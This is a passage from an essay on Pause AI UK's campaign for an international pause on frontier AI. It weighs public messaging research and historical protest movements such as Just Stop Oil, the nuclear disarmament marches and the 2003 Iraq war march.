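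In a survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand accurately. Many articles concentrated on the disruption its protests caused. Public support for banning new oil and gas licences fell in the summer of 2023 and had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues attributed the fall more to the government's arguments about energy security than to the protests. The later Labour government went ahead with a ban, but nobody can say whether it would have done so without the protests.

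The name "Pause AI" can suggest a broader demand than the group makes, much as "Just Stop Oil" sounds like a demand to end all use of oil at once. As technology secretary, Liz Kendall rejected a pause, saying it would leave AI "to be exploited by other nations to their advantage and our disadvantage". PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* replied that the group wanted an international agreement covering only the most powerful systems. Since a cabinet minister argued against a halt in Britain alone, which the group isn't asking for, many voters have probably misunderstood the demand too.

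An experiment with news articles found slightly better results for disruption. In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt gave 2,573 British adults one of 100 real articles about disruptive environmental protests and compared their views with those of 649 people who read nothing. Reading an article raised the share who named the environment as one of the country's top problems from 13% to about 26%. Support for environmental policies rose by 3 points, but the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5. The results are preliminary, and nobody knows how long the effect of one article lasts.

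Pause AI UK's marches are peaceful and orderly, which helps them avoid the hostility that Just Stop Oil attracted but also gives editors much less reason to send a reporter.

### Is extinction the wrong message?

Even good coverage might not help if people don't respond to the subject. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. They suggested that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect an AI takeover with their own lives. In their surveys of five countries, including Britain, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

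Web searches followed the same pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the famous 2023 warnings, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until stories about AI and suicide appeared in August 2025.

This work predates the resignations of September 2026, when warnings of extinction brought in tens of thousands of sign-ups. Both findings can be true, because a message that doesn't move most people may still lead a small minority to act. That is enough for a march, but a government that wants to be re-elected has to consider everyone else. Miller partly agrees with the criticism. He has written that job losses and autonomous weapons will motivate many people more than extinction, and calls those concerns a "good stepping stone". But he won't make them the main demand, because he thinks a weaker message would draw attention away from the worst risks.

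### From Aldermaston to the Iraq war

Britain's nuclear disarmament movement faced a problem similar to Pause AI UK's. Its supporters feared the end of civilisation, and Britain couldn't remove the danger alone. At Easter 1958, a few thousand people set out on the first big march, from London to the nuclear weapons centre at Aldermaston. Within a few years the rallies drew tens of thousands. In 1960 the Labour Party's conference voted for Britain to give up its nuclear weapons, but it reversed the vote a year later, and Britain still has them.

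The movement can claim some credit for a smaller success, the 1963 treaty in which Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. By then parents had spent years worrying about radioactive fallout in milk, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the world close to nuclear war. Miller hopes for roughly the same sequence, with a movement already in place when a terrifying near miss makes leaders willing to negotiate. However, the treaty only moved testing underground, and all three countries went on building weapons. An AI disaster could similarly lead to an agreement on testing and reporting that lets companies keep training larger models.

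Nuclear campaigners also had advantages that Pause AI UK lacks, since nobody has seen AI destroy a city. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and that millions of people remembered seeing their own cities bombed.

Systematic evidence on movements of this kind is discouraging. In *Useless Protest?*, Giugni compared protest with policy over about two decades for the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements. The movements had little or no effect on their own, and any effect they did have came in combination with favourable public opinion and allies in government. Dozens of parliamentarians are sympathetic to Pause AI UK, but no British government has supported a pause.

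The march against the Iraq war suggests that even the million people in Miller's second scenario might not change policy. On 15 February 2003 the police counted about 750,000 marchers in London, and the organisers claimed up to two million. Tony Blair's government joined the invasion the following month. Blair had already committed himself to the United States, and the main opposition party supported the war, so the marchers had few ways to stop him. A government facing an AI disaster might be less sure of its course, but it could still refuse the marchers' demands, and even if it agreed with them it would have to persuade the American and Chinese governments.

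### Could a small march do harm?

A disappointing turnout could damage the cause if ministers treat the crowd as a measure of public feeling. They might compare several hundred marchers with the tens of thousands of sign-ups and conclude that few voters care. The risk is smaller if Madestam and colleagues are right that rallies work mainly by bringing people together, since even a small crowd can do that. Gethin and Pons also found that protests generally don't cause a backlash unless they become violent. A small, peaceful march is much more likely to have no effect than to set the cause back.

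The size of the demand is more of a worry. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments in which 2,772 people were told about a campaign group whose aims and tactics varied, and then about a moderate group that was always the same. In the experiment on animal rights, a radical aim reduced support for the first group about twice as much as radical tactics did. Vandalism and threats by the first group made the moderate group look reasonable by comparison, so people liked it slightly more, but radical aims had no such effect.

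Pause AI UK combines a drastic aim with mild tactics. If the public sees a pause as extreme, Simpson and colleagues' results suggest that the group will lose support and do little to help moderate campaigners who want a testing law, but won't harm them. It is far from certain that the public does see a pause as extreme, since most respondents to YouGov's 2023 poll backed a ban on smarter-than-human AI.

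Opponents of a policy can themselves associate its supporters with a protest group. In 2023 a Conservative minister, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". A minister who disliked an AI bill could similarly describe its supporters as people who want to switch off AI, even if the bill only required testing.

If the movement became more successful, others might also use the pressure it creates for their own ends. Ministers who felt they had to do something could let the big AI companies decide which research is safe, and the companies could then block smaller rivals and continue their own work. Some historians think American railway companies did much the same with the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress had set up in 1887 to control them. Miller thinks the group's name offers some protection, because the demand is in the name. It would be hard to call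 a panel of AI companies a pause while those companies were still training larger models.
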